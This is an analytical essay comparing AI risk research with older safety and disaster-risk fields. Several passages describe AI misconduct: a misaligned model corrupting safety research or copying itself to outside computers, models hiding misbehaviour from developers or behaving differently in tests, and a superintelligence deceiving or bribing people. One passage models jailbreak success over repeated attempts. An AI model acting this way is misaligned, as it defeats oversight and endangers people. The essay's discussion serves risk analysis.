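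To get a limit for other numbers of deaths, analysts draw a line through the fixed point. They use logarithmic scales, on which each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten. With a slope of minus one, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare:

F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N

| Deaths | Highest tolerable frequency a year |
|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 |
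| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million |
| 8 billion | 1.25 in a trillion |

The arithmetic in the last row is correct, but HSE's criterion can't justify the result. HSE warned that the criterion might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and human extinction would involve 160 million times as many deaths as the 50 in the criterion. The criterion also applies to a single site, so if several AI companies could each cause the same catastrophe, someone would have to decide how to divide the permitted risk among them.

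The choice of slope also greatly affects a limit extrapolated this far. *Societal risk criteria*, a guide by the consultancy TÜV Rheinland, explains that a steeper line reflects greater aversion to accidents with many deaths, and that criteria vary widely between regulators. The Dutch government has used a slope of minus two for industrial sites. From HSE's starting point, that slope would make the limit for eight billion deaths another 160 million times lower. Neither slope accounts for the future generations that extinction would prevent.

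No one could show that a technology met such a limit, either. If a reviewer sees even a one-in-a-million chance that the analysis contains a mistake that invalidates it, that chance is 800,000 times larger than the limit.

### Limits on capability

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own by May 2024. The companies built these frameworks around capability thresholds, which are abilities that require stronger safeguards once a model has them. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons.

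Anthropic said it loosely modelled its original structure, the AI Safety Levels, on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Both sets of levels match precautions to the degree of danger without setting a tolerable probability of an accident.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the 12 frameworks that companies had published with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the frameworks stated a tolerable risk as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions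 of dollars in damage, but did not give the probability it would accept. xAI specified more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage for certain kinds of misuse, but did not state a tolerance for loss of control.

The median framework scored 18% overall and the best 34%. These scores measure how closely the documents match one ideal, not how safe the companies are. The ideal comes from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025), and Campos also worked on the evaluation. Campos and colleagues prefer a risk tolerance expressed as a probability and a severity over a period of time, such as less than a given chance of a given amount of damage per year. The finding about missing probabilities doesn't depend on the scoring, because anyone can check it in the frameworks.

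### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk

AI risk researchers knew about the older techniques before most companies had a framework. Barrett and Baum used fault trees to analyse a possible catastrophe from superintelligent AI in 2017, and in 2023 Koessler and Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques that AI companies could adopt from other industries.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, then proposed using limits on risk to set limits on capability. A company would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then model how harm could occur to find the capability level at which the risk becomes too high. It would base day-to-day decisions mainly on this capability threshold, because testers can measure what an AI system does more easily than the harm it will cause.

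An invented example shows what this requires. Suppose an AI model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Ten groups a year try to get its help, and the safeguards stop 99% of them. Let *u* be the amount by which the model's help raises a group's chance of success. The added risk is roughly

10 × 0.01 × *u* = 0.1*u*

so *u* can be no more than 0.0001, or one hundredth of a percentage point. If 100 groups try, the limit on *u* falls to a tenth of that. The company still has to work out which test score corresponds to such an improvement, and nobody has good data on that or on the number of groups.

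This is a strong practical reason to use capability thresholds. But the calculation also shows that a company that sets one without a risk threshold can miss increases in risk that occur without any change to the model, such as when more people want to misuse an ability or the safeguards get weaker. Its threshold for cyberattacks may also allow far more risk than its threshold for biological weapons without anyone noticing.

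Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. However, such a limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. They therefore want estimates to inform decisions but not determine them, and think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

### A reliability engineer's review

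MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025), written by a former ExxonMobil engineer, compares AI development with the oil industry. Oil companies place each hazard on a risk matrix, a grid of probability against severity. The highest risk they routinely accept from a single source is, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. If a risk is much higher and they cannot reduce it even temporarily, they may shut down the whole plant.

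The engineer took a 5–10% probability of human extinction from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, since there are no past cases to count. For comparison, Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, recalled in a 1959 interview that he would have accepted no more than a 3 in a million chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The engineer guessed that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk 10- to 100-fold, and that a massive investment in alignment research would reduce it another 10-fold. Even the lower starting estimate of 5%, combined with the largest reductions, would leave a risk of 5 in 100,000, about 17 times Compton's limit.

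The engineer noted that the 5% risk covers a whole field over an unspecified period, while industrial limits apply to one project for a year. The figure also comes from a survey rather than a risk assessment. Correcting for the period would make little difference, because 5% spread evenly over 50 years is still about 0.1% a year, or 800 million times the limit that the extended HSE line gives. The dispute is mostly about the estimate, since people who believe the survey figure don't need to know whether the line is exactly right, and those who don't believe it will reject the conclusion whatever the limit.

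Engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. The review also argues, without relying on any estimate, that training an AI model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive without getting caught, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

The engineer also asked AI companies to publish their residual risk, which is the risk left after safeguards. The engineer knew of no leading company that had given a concrete estimate.

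### Risk reports without numbers

Two months later, Anthropic (2026) partly met that request by announcing reports that would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires these reports to analyse the absolute risk left after safeguards and to explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy still relies on capability thresholds and calls for a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, without putting a number on "significantly".

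The August 2026 report came closer to a probabilistic assessment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the report, describes how Anthropic considered eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as corrupting safety research or copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic divided most of the risk into three types of misalignment and wrote the risk from each as a product of three terms. But it rated the terms in words, such as "low" and "very low", which can't be multiplied to give a probability. If "low" means 1 in 10, the product of three low terms is 1 in 1,000, but if it means 1 in 100, the product is 1 in a million.

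Several of the ratings also depend on the claim that models probably can't misbehave without Anthropic noticing. If that claim is wrong, several terms rise together. The reactor study's critics would have recognised this as a common-cause problem, like a careless mechanic disabling both pumps.

Outsiders can at least question a published rating. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the previous report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Without numbers, readers can't tell whether this means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

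Some companies also judge their risk relative to competitors, whereas HSE's limit for a chemical plant does not rise when a neighbouring plant is dangerous. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the world might become less safe. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that increases that look small to each company can accumulate. If ten companies in turn each raise total risk by 10%, it grows by a factor of about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰).

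Current laws do not set a numerical limit on AI risk. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". But the Code allows them to define these thresholds as levels of capability, so they need not state a probability. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for violating it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it does not specify a probability. Because developers have to keep their own promises rather than meet a common limit, they have some reason to promise little.

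### Whether anyone can know the probabilities

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson argues that probabilistic risk assessment is a poor way to understand the safety of complex systems, especially those that depend on software, so she would not regard a missing probability as the main fault in these documents. Engineers can count how often a type of pump wears out, but they have no comparable failure rate for a mistake in a program's requirements, such as the one that probably destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. Leveson's own methods, STAMP and STPA, do not assign probabilities.

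Risk analysts can reply that people who decide to go ahead have accepted some level of risk whether or not they state it. Stating a number lets others challenge the decision, and even a rough estimate can show which assumption matters most. The NRC's experience supports a compromise. The agency still uses probabilistic assessment but combines the results with engineering judgement.

Aviation makes another compromise, setting a strict numerical limit but using a substitute where the probability can't be measured. Under American guidance, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For software, the industry's standard requires more rigorous development the worse the consequences of an error would be, rather than a calculated failure rate.

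Leveson's objection only partly applies to AI models. Developers can run a model a million times and count how often its safeguards fail, which they could not usefully do with the lander's software. Stelling and colleagues suggest limits on such failure rates, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to bypass safeguards. But the measured rate describes only the attempts that testers made. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once, and a skilled attacker would have better odds. The figure would be even less informative if the model behaved differently during tests.

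Capability thresholds therefore serve a different purpose from tolerable-risk limits and are not a reinvention of them. Anthropic openly modelled its first version on biosafety. Like aviation's rules for software, thresholds are a reasonable alternative where nobody can estimate the risk well. But most companies use them in a simplified form, without saying how much risk a threshold is supposed to allow. Given Leveson's argument, companies need not claim a precise estimate of the risk, but they should still say how much risk they are willing to impose on other people, because they can decide that without measuring the risk.

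## Existential risk and the study of disasters

Limits such as HSE's cover how often accidents happen and how many people they kill. Disaster researchers also study why similar events kill many people in one place and few in another. In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti probably killed more than 100,000 people. A magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile the next month released about 500 times as much energy but killed about 500 people. Location explains part of the difference, because the Haitian earthquake struck close to a crowded capital and the Chilean one began offshore. Chile also had strict building rules and mostly enforced them.

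### The parts of a risk

Nathaniel Cooke wrote an introduction to risk research for forecasters and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, edited it. Cooke lists five things that determine a risk, and one of the examples is an earthquake that hits a village:

- The hazard is the harmful event, here the earthquake.
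- Exposure means the people and things in its path. This village lies in an earthquake zone.
- Vulnerability is whatever makes them likely to suffer harm, such as badly built houses and the lack of a warning system.
- Capacity is what people can use to cope, including tools, skills and experience of earlier disasters.
- Response is what people do just before, during or after the event. A relief operation can save lives, but it can also make things worse.

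Researchers often write this as a multiplication. In 1979, a United Nations expert group multiplied hazard, vulnerability, and the people and property exposed. Cooke warns against putting numbers into such a formula, because it is only shorthand for what makes up a risk, and some of the parts overlap. But the multiplication does show that there is no disaster if any of the three factors is zero, as when an earthquake strikes an empty desert.

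The pressure-and-release model, which Blaikie and colleagues set out in their 1994 book *At Risk*, explains where vulnerability comes from. In this model, people are squeezed between a hazard and their own vulnerability, which builds up in three stages. Root causes are large and often old features of a society, such as who owns the land. They lead to dynamic pressures, such as a city growing faster than inspectors can check its buildings. These pressures produce unsafe conditions, such as cheap brick houses on a steep slope. Strengthening the houses deals only with the last stage, so the next families to arrive may build the same way on the same slope.

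Such explanations are harder to test the further back they go, because an economic system or a history of colonial rule lies behind almost everything in a country, including the parts that survive earthquakes well. The model is most useful when someone can show each step from the distant cause to the weak wall.

### Sorting catastrophes by hazard

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal: it would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He then described possible catastrophes one at a time. His list of sudden extinctions, roughly in order of likelihood, began with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and nuclear war. A badly programmed superintelligence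 came fourth. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked.

Bostrom acknowledged that people had long experience of disasters such as earthquakes, epidemics and the chemical accident at Bhopal. He thought this experience a poor guide to existential risk because people had gained it by trial and error. He was right that nobody can learn from an extinction after it happens. But disaster researchers had been arguing since the 1970s that people should reduce vulnerability before a disaster, and this advice doesn't depend on surviving one first.

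He also recognized that hazards can have social causes. He pointed out that engineers could in principle make nanotechnology very safe, just as they could use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes, but that an arms race might prevent this. A disaster researcher would call the arms race a dynamic pressure.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put numbers on such a list in *The Precipice* (2020). His table gives the chance that each source will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. Ord counts extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes.

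| Source | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1 million |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

If the sources are independent, these rows combine to about 18%, close to Ord's total, and AI accounts for more than half of that risk. Ord said each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a sympathetic review, finds even that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject. It also finds it unclear whether the AI row covers people who deliberately misuse an obedient system.

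Some catastrophes would not fit in a single row of Ord's table. Cooke imagines climate change, inequality and AI-written misinformation driving a group of terrorists to release engineered viruses, which kill everyone because governments respond badly. This would presumably count as an engineered pandemic. But if every one of those conditions was necessary, removing any of them would have prevented the whole catastrophe. The reductions in risk from removing each condition would therefore add up to more than the total risk, which a table of separate causes cannot show.

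Ord deals with part of this problem through "risk factors", such as war between great powers, which raise the chance of an existential catastrophe without directly causing one. Cremer and Kemp (2024) reply in *Democratising Risk*, first circulated in 2021, that nobody understands society well enough to separate direct risks from indirect ones. They would ask how much an event raises the overall chance of extinction, and by which routes. This question is better but harder to answer, and anyone dividing a budget between AI and asteroids still needs a rough idea of how large each risk is, which the disaster researchers' five parts do not provide.

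### An attack on a power grid

Suppose criminals use an AI agent to break into the software that runs a country's electricity supply in midwinter. Ord's table hardly covers this scenario. The AI did what its users wanted, so it may not count as unaligned. A national blackout is also far from an existential catastrophe, so it could at most be a risk factor.

An analyst who treats the AI agent as the hazard would estimate the chance of an attack and look for ways to reduce it. The developer could train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse and limit who can use the strongest version, and the police could look for the criminals. Examining the other parts of the risk adds several more options.

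| Part | What the analyst might find | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Anyone can reach some of the grid's controls through the internet | Disconnect the controls that don't need a connection |
| Vulnerability | Every region uses the same software, and hospitals have fuel for two days | Use different software in different regions, and store more fuel |
| Vulnerability | An intelligence agency knows of a flaw in the software and keeps it secret | Require the agency to report such flaws to the manufacturer |
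| Capacity | Few engineers can restart the grid by hand | Train more of them, and stock spare transformers |
| Response | The government may blame a rival country and retaliate before it has evidence | Agree beforehand who will investigate, and keep a line open to the rival |

The next step in the pressure-and-release model is to explain why every region uses the same software. Perhaps it was the cheapest, and the regulator rewards low prices but not spare capacity. If so, replacing the software alone would fix the problem only temporarily, because the companies would still have a reason to choose the same cheap product next time.

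A made-up example shows how these measures differ. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a successful attack, which would cut off 40 million people for two weeks, and 10 in every 100,000 of them would die.

| Measure | Yearly chance of success | People cut off | Deaths per 100,000 | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 40 million | 10 | 80 |
| The AI's safeguards stop half the attacks | 1% | 40 million | 10 | 40 |
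| Engineers restart the grid within two days | 2% | 40 million | 1 | 8 |
| Four regions use different software | 2% for each region | 10 million in each | 10 | 80 |

In the last row, one flaw can no longer black out the whole country, although the expected number of deaths stays at 80 because the attackers now have four systems to try. A single successful attack now kills about 1,000 people instead of 4,000, and if the four attacks are independent, the chance that all of them succeed in the same year is 0.02⁴, or about 1 in 6 million. People who worry about global catastrophes care most about the worst cases, so they have more reason than most to want varied software.

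An engineer at an electricity company would think of most of these measures without reading any disaster research. The scheme is a checklist that helps most when the people analysing the risk know a lot about AI models but little about power grids.

### The scheme reaches existential risk research

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) openly adopted the scheme in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. They described existential risk as a product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, and cited *At Risk* for this breakdown. They were mainly concerned with slow collapses in which no single spectacular event kills everyone.

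Liu and colleagues also sorted vulnerabilities by their origin. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and air. Others exist because nobody has acted, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids. Careless action creates more, for example when power grids become centralised and uniform. People also maintain some vulnerabilities on purpose. A country that keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack accepts a higher risk of accidental war to deter its enemies. Intelligence services keep software flaws secret so they can use them later.

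They also apply this thinking to AI. Better AI surveillance could stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a dictatorship find its opponents. It might make nuclear war more likely by revealing where a country hides its weapons. Someone who considered only the pandemic would count the surveillance as a safety measure.

Liu and colleagues' list is very broad, however. It includes both nuclear missiles and greetings that involve close contact, which can spread disease, with no way to decide which matters more. They accept that the added complexity makes it harder to plan a response, and leave open whether the benefits are worth it.

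*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorts catastrophes by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. For the last of these, it follows the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, which 187 UN member states adopted in 2015. This method is good for finding measures that help against several hazards. An asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so a way to produce food with little sun would be useful after any of them. An analyst who studies each hazard separately will see only part of that benefit.

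Both papers appeared in a special issue of *Futures*. In the issue's introduction, *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that existing research usually focused on single "knock out" events. They noted that separate communities already studied disaster response and resilience, and that existential risk researchers needed stronger connections with them.

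Cremer and Kemp later gave more weight to response, which climate scientists had begun to treat as a source of risk. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died under governments with more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. The powers may not have caused the deaths, since governments that write such powers into law may differ in other ways. But disaster researchers have found that mass panic, a common justification for emergency powers, is largely a myth. If a government feared panic after the attack on the grid and shut down the internet, it would stop people from finding out which hospitals still had power.

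People working on existential risk and people working on disaster risk now engage with each other. According to *What could go wrong?*, a blog post on lists of possible crises, the UN's disaster risk office published a report in 2023 on hazards that could become global or existential catastrophes when combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures. In their review of existential risk research, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Sundaram and Mani (2025) thank a member of that office for supporting the work.

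### How strong the criticism is

Cooke says effective altruists, forecasters and related groups usually think about risk along "idiosyncratic and limited lines". The best evidence is how well-known works are organised. Bostrom's paper and Ord's table are organised by hazard, and Liu and colleagues say the same of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 collection Bostrom co-edited.

The claim about how a whole community thinks has much weaker support. Cooke concedes that it is difficult to cite an absence of sophisticated reasoning, and refers readers to a then-unpublished survey of leading authors. Cooke also notes that effective altruism conferences list only hazards as areas of interest, but a community can organize its topics by hazard and still consider what makes people vulnerable to them.

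But some existential risk researchers had looked beyond hazards before 2018, although the best-known books and papers gave hazards more space. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce had studied how to feed people when little sunlight reaches the ground, and Seth Baum and others had written about refuges in which some people could survive a catastrophe. In the disaster researchers' terms, this is work on capacity and exposure.

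Cremer and Kemp suggest that many authors concentrate on hazards because they believe nobody can stop a technology from arriving. They show that several influential texts treat stopping a technology as very hard, undesirable or impossible. Their link between this belief and the focus on hazards is a guess, and they present it as one. A simpler explanation is that a list of hazards is the easiest way to introduce the subject to new readers.

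None of these papers tests whether the five-part scheme leads to better decisions. Their examples of measures that other analysts might miss are a good reason to try the scheme, but they do not show how often analysts miss such measures.

### If nobody is out of reach

The scheme seems least useful for the danger that AI risk researchers fear most. A hostile superintelligence might be able to reach everyone on Earth and overcome any defence. Exposure and vulnerability would then both be complete, and the only way to reduce the risk would be to prevent the hazard. Disaster planners also think in a cycle of mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery, but recovery is impossible after an extinction. Liu and colleagues concede something similar about a few extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable. Avin and colleagues say that ordinary disaster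 response is inadequate where there is little time to react and "no second chance".

Cooke answers that even complete exposure to a superintelligence would come about through a series of steps, which people could interrupt. Nobody is exposed to one today. A company would have to decide to train the system, for example, and then to connect it to the outside world or let it run laboratories and factories.

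This is true, but AI risk researchers can fairly say that they were already studying those steps as prevention, control or governance. As early as 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled how racing each other could lead developers to take more risks. Calling the same decisions "exposure" doesn't add a new way to stop them.

A better answer is that an AI system's power depends partly on the vulnerabilities it can exploit. Bostrom's example assumes that a superintelligence's intellectual advantage gives it the power to destroy humanity. A system far beyond human ability might be able to do this however well people had prepared. But a system only somewhat more capable than its opponents would need computers it can break into, people it can bribe or deceive, and perhaps a laboratory that fills orders without checking them. People can reduce each of these vulnerabilities in advance.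 The scheme is therefore most useful for AI systems that are dangerous but not unstoppable, and nobody knows how long such systems will be the strongest ones.

Even then, analysts would have to adapt it to an intelligent opponent, as they would with system safety methods. Strengthening nine out of ten houses in a town makes most of its people safer in an earthquake, but an attacker may only need a little longer to get into a grid after engineers close nine of the ten ways in.

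### An older idea left unused

Bostrom and Ord classify catastrophes to compare them and find out which deserve the most attention. The disaster researchers' older scheme divides a single risk into parts to find out what people can change, so Bostrom and Ord did not reinvent it. Both the 1979 formula and *At Risk* were in print before Bostrom's 2002 paper, but no prominent work on existential risk seems to have used them until 2018, when Liu and colleagues borrowed the approach and fully credited it.

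The earlier work on food and refuges may be an exception. It may have developed the idea of capacity independently or with good knowledge of the disaster literature. Only its references and the recollections of the people who wrote it could settle which.

It is also unclear how far the borrowing has spread. Ord's table appeared two years after the special issue and is still organized by hazard. The editors who reprinted the paper by Liu and colleagues in 2024 say its approach has been widely adopted, but their only examples are other chapters in the same book.

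## What the duplication cost

The six cases differ in how much work from older fields AI researchers repeated, and in whether they also learned about the weaknesses that researchers in those fields had already found in their methods.

| Case | Earlier work | AI risk research | Years between | Verdict | Did known warnings come along? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Collingridge, 1980 | Soares and colleagues, 2014 | 34 | Two ideas under one word, with some reasoning repeated independently | No |
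| Expert forecasts | RAND's Delphi panels, 1964 | Surveys of AI researchers, from 2016 | 52 | Ordinary polling, though the criticism of experts may be a reinvention | Partly |
| Accidents in which every part works | Leveson's accident model, early 2000s | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | More than 10 | Probable reinvention, with a new mechanism added | No |
| Safety cases | British nuclear industry, 1965 | Clymer and colleagues, 2024 | 59 | Borrowing | Yes, in writing |
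| Limits on risk | *Reactor Safety Study*, 1975 | Anthropic's first framework, 2023 | 48 | A different tool, modelled on biosafety levels | Partly |
| The parts of a disaster risk | United Nations formula, 1979 | Liu and colleagues, 2018 | 39 | Late borrowing | Yes, from 2018 |

The number of years shows how old an idea was but doesn't measure lost time, since nobody could have written a safety case for a language model in 1965. Only the accident case looks mainly like a reinvention, so much of any loss must have come from borrowing late or incompletely rather than from repeating work.

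### Four kinds of cost

The most obvious loss was the time spent working out ideas already in print, but it seems to have been small. Most of *Concrete Problems* is about systems that learn, and reading the earlier work would not have made that part unnecessary. Soares and colleagues would still have needed their mathematics if they had read Collingridge, because he did not consider machines that resist their programmers. Armstrong and Sotala repeated Sackman's complaint about experts, but they had to collect new evidence to apply it to AI.

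The evidence of delay is better, especially in system safety. Leveson's method for finding hazards was available well before analysts applied it to the most advanced AI models in 2025. But companies could not have applied it to their AI agents until they had built some, so the delay that mattered was probably a few years. Existential risk researchers did not make prominent use of the disaster researchers' scheme until 16 years after Bostrom's 2002 paper. Some measures the scheme suggests, such as using varied software in power grids, would have been useful throughout that time. Delay matters less in the other cases. For example, AI risk researchers were using fault trees by 2017, before any company had a frontier safety framework.

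The duplication could do the most harm by leading AI researchers to repeat known mistakes. The clearest example is treating a reliable model as a safe one. Other examples are surveys that don't ask experts to explain their disagreements, and risk ratings that depend on the same assumption. But knowing about a mistake doesn't always prevent it. AI researchers borrowed safety cases along with the main criticisms of them, yet many AI safety cases still begin with a finished model.

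Reinvention might also reduce AI researchers' credibility with regulators and engineers. Some engineers, including Dobbe and Feakins, have been critical, while Bloomfield and Rushby advised the UK's AI Safety Institute at its invitation. These exchanges show disagreement but don't show that AI researchers lost influence. Establishing that would require an example of a regulator who gave AI researchers' advice less weight because the researchers seemed not to know the older work, and none of the six cases includes one.

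### Six unlearned lessons

The fullest argument that AI developers are repeating known mistakes is *Unsafe at any AUC*, which computer scientist Joshua Kroll and three colleagues published in July 2026. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model classifies things.) They reviewed research on past disasters, drew six lessons from the causes, and looked for the same patterns in technology companies.

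| Lesson | Example from a disaster | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold, but NASA launched it | Developers treat benchmark scores as evidence of safety |
| Incentives can override safety | Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
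| Constant rush uses up safety margins | The US Navy cut safety work from an overhaul of the submarine Scorpion, which was later lost | Companies see themselves as racing and release products quickly |
| People hide bad news | Silicon Valley Bank's stress test revealed a weakness, and staff changed the model's assumptions | Managers sideline research on harms |
| Safe parts do not make a safe system | At Chernobyl, investigators found no single failed component to blame | Developers rely on filters and guard models |
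| Blame moves to the operator | Pilots took the blame for the crash of Air France flight 447 | A "human in the loop" answers for the machine's errors |

In one of the AI examples, American hospitals used a program to decide which patients needed extra care. Its developers used past spending on a patient to measure how ill the patient was. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, the program underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had been worried about bias but did not notice that their choice of measure had introduced it.

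Kroll and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the lessons and did not collect a dataset. Many organisations rush their work or discourage bad news and never have a disaster, and without comparing them we can't tell how much these habits raise the risk. The AI column shows that similar habits exist, but not how common they are. It is also limited evidence about AI risk research, because Kroll and colleagues set aside existential risk and concentrate on present harms. They cite Hendrycks among those who assume that safety concepts must be reinvented for AI, although he was citing Leveson by 2022.

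NASA, Boeing and the US Navy had disasters despite employing safety engineers and having decades of experience, so ignorance of the literature was not the cause. If incentives were the main cause, AI companies might have made the same mistakes even if every researcher had read Perrow and Leveson. The separation of the literatures therefore accounts for only part of the cost of those mistakes.

Some of the older findings would still be useful. AI researchers have proposed writing a case against each safety case. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was insincere or the group saw it as a formality. A company can learn from this literature, rather than from an accident, that a critic also needs independence, information and some power over the decision.

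### What duplicated research costs elsewhere

Researchers have measured the harm from duplication most directly in medicine. In *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials* (2023), Jia, Liang and colleagues examined trials of four standard treatments for a serious type of heart attack. They called a trial redundant if it was still recruiting patients a year after national guidelines had made the treatment routine. Of 983 trials in mainland China, 775 were redundant. The 18,819 patients in the redundant trials' control groups went without the treatment, and Jia and colleagues estimated that this caused 3,305 additional cardiac events, including 1,091 deaths. All the redundant trials showed that the treatment worked, and the next Chinese guideline cited none of them.

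The exact numbers are uncertain because the estimate compares treated patients with untreated ones and most of the trials were poorly designed. More importantly, separate literatures can't explain this duplication, because the answer was in the national guidelines of the doctors' own specialty.

*Meta-research evaluating redundancy and use of systematic reviews when planning new studies* (Lund, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar, earlier case. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that a heart attack treatment reduced deaths. By 1988, researchers had enrolled another 34,542 patients, about 93% of the total, in 25 more trials. These made the estimate of the benefit more precise but barely changed it.

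Duplicating theory usually does less harm than duplicating clinical trials. The New York Times' *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered* (2006) tells how Rakesh Vohra and Dean Foster published a randomised rule for choosing between forecasts, then learned that others had discovered it at least 16 times since the 1950s, under names including "Bayesian Regret" and "Controlled Random Walks". Vohra said it wasn't obvious how anyone could search for the result. Doctors had also run 64 trials of whether the drug aprotinin reduced transfusions during surgery, though anyone could have found the earlier ones by typing the drug's name into a database. A later study of 4,374 patients suggested that aprotinin might raise the risk of heart attacks, strokes and kidney failure, which the small trials could not have shown. The repeated trials used up patients who might have helped to answer a different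 question.

AI risk researchers mostly repeated arguments on paper, so their duplication resembles Vohra's more than that of the heart attack trials. But in the medical cases, the wasted labour was a small part of the harm compared with the deaths of people who did not get a treatment already known to work. The closest equivalents in AI are delay and repeated mistakes, so a count of wasted research hours could miss most of the harm.

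Patents provide better evidence of what happens when people can see earlier work sooner. A law that took effect in November 2000 made the US patent office publish most applications 18 months after filing, instead of waiting until it granted the patent. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) counted how often examiners rejected later claims because an earlier patent covered them or made them obvious. It compared patents filed just before and just after the change, and checked the result with two other methods. Earlier publication reduced duplicated claims by 2.9% to 14.3%.

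Most of the duplication therefore remained, even though inventors and their lawyers have strong financial reasons to check what others have filed. *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) studied the same law and found that patents on similar inventions came to overlap less and patents on distant but related inventions came to overlap more. Inventors seem to have moved away from what their close competitors had already claimed and picked up more ideas from further away, and the second effect would matter more for AI risk research.

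### When a search pays

A researcher should look for older work if

*p* × *R* > *S*

where *p* is the chance of finding a usable answer, *R* is the cost of working it out again, and *S* is the cost of the search. This follows the approach that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called the economy of research, which weighs what a line of work is likely to yield against what it costs. *Scientific Promise* (2026) points out that such a calculation requires knowing all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, which is doubtful in foundational research. A researcher can seldom know *p*, but the rule still helps to show what it depends on.

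To find an answer in another field, a researcher has to think of the words that lead to it, and the field has to contain it. For *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987), Furnas, Landauer and colleagues asked people to name objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the chance that two people preferred the same term was below 20%. Specialists make the right words harder to find by developing their own terms. According to *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication* (2023), earlier research found that papers with more of a discipline's jargon receive fewer citations from other disciplines.

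In a hypothetical example, an idea takes 40 days to work out, and there is a 50% chance that another field has already published it. One round of searching takes two days. If the idea has been published, a researcher who knows the other field's terms has a 90% chance of finding it, while one who has to guess the terms has a 20% chance.

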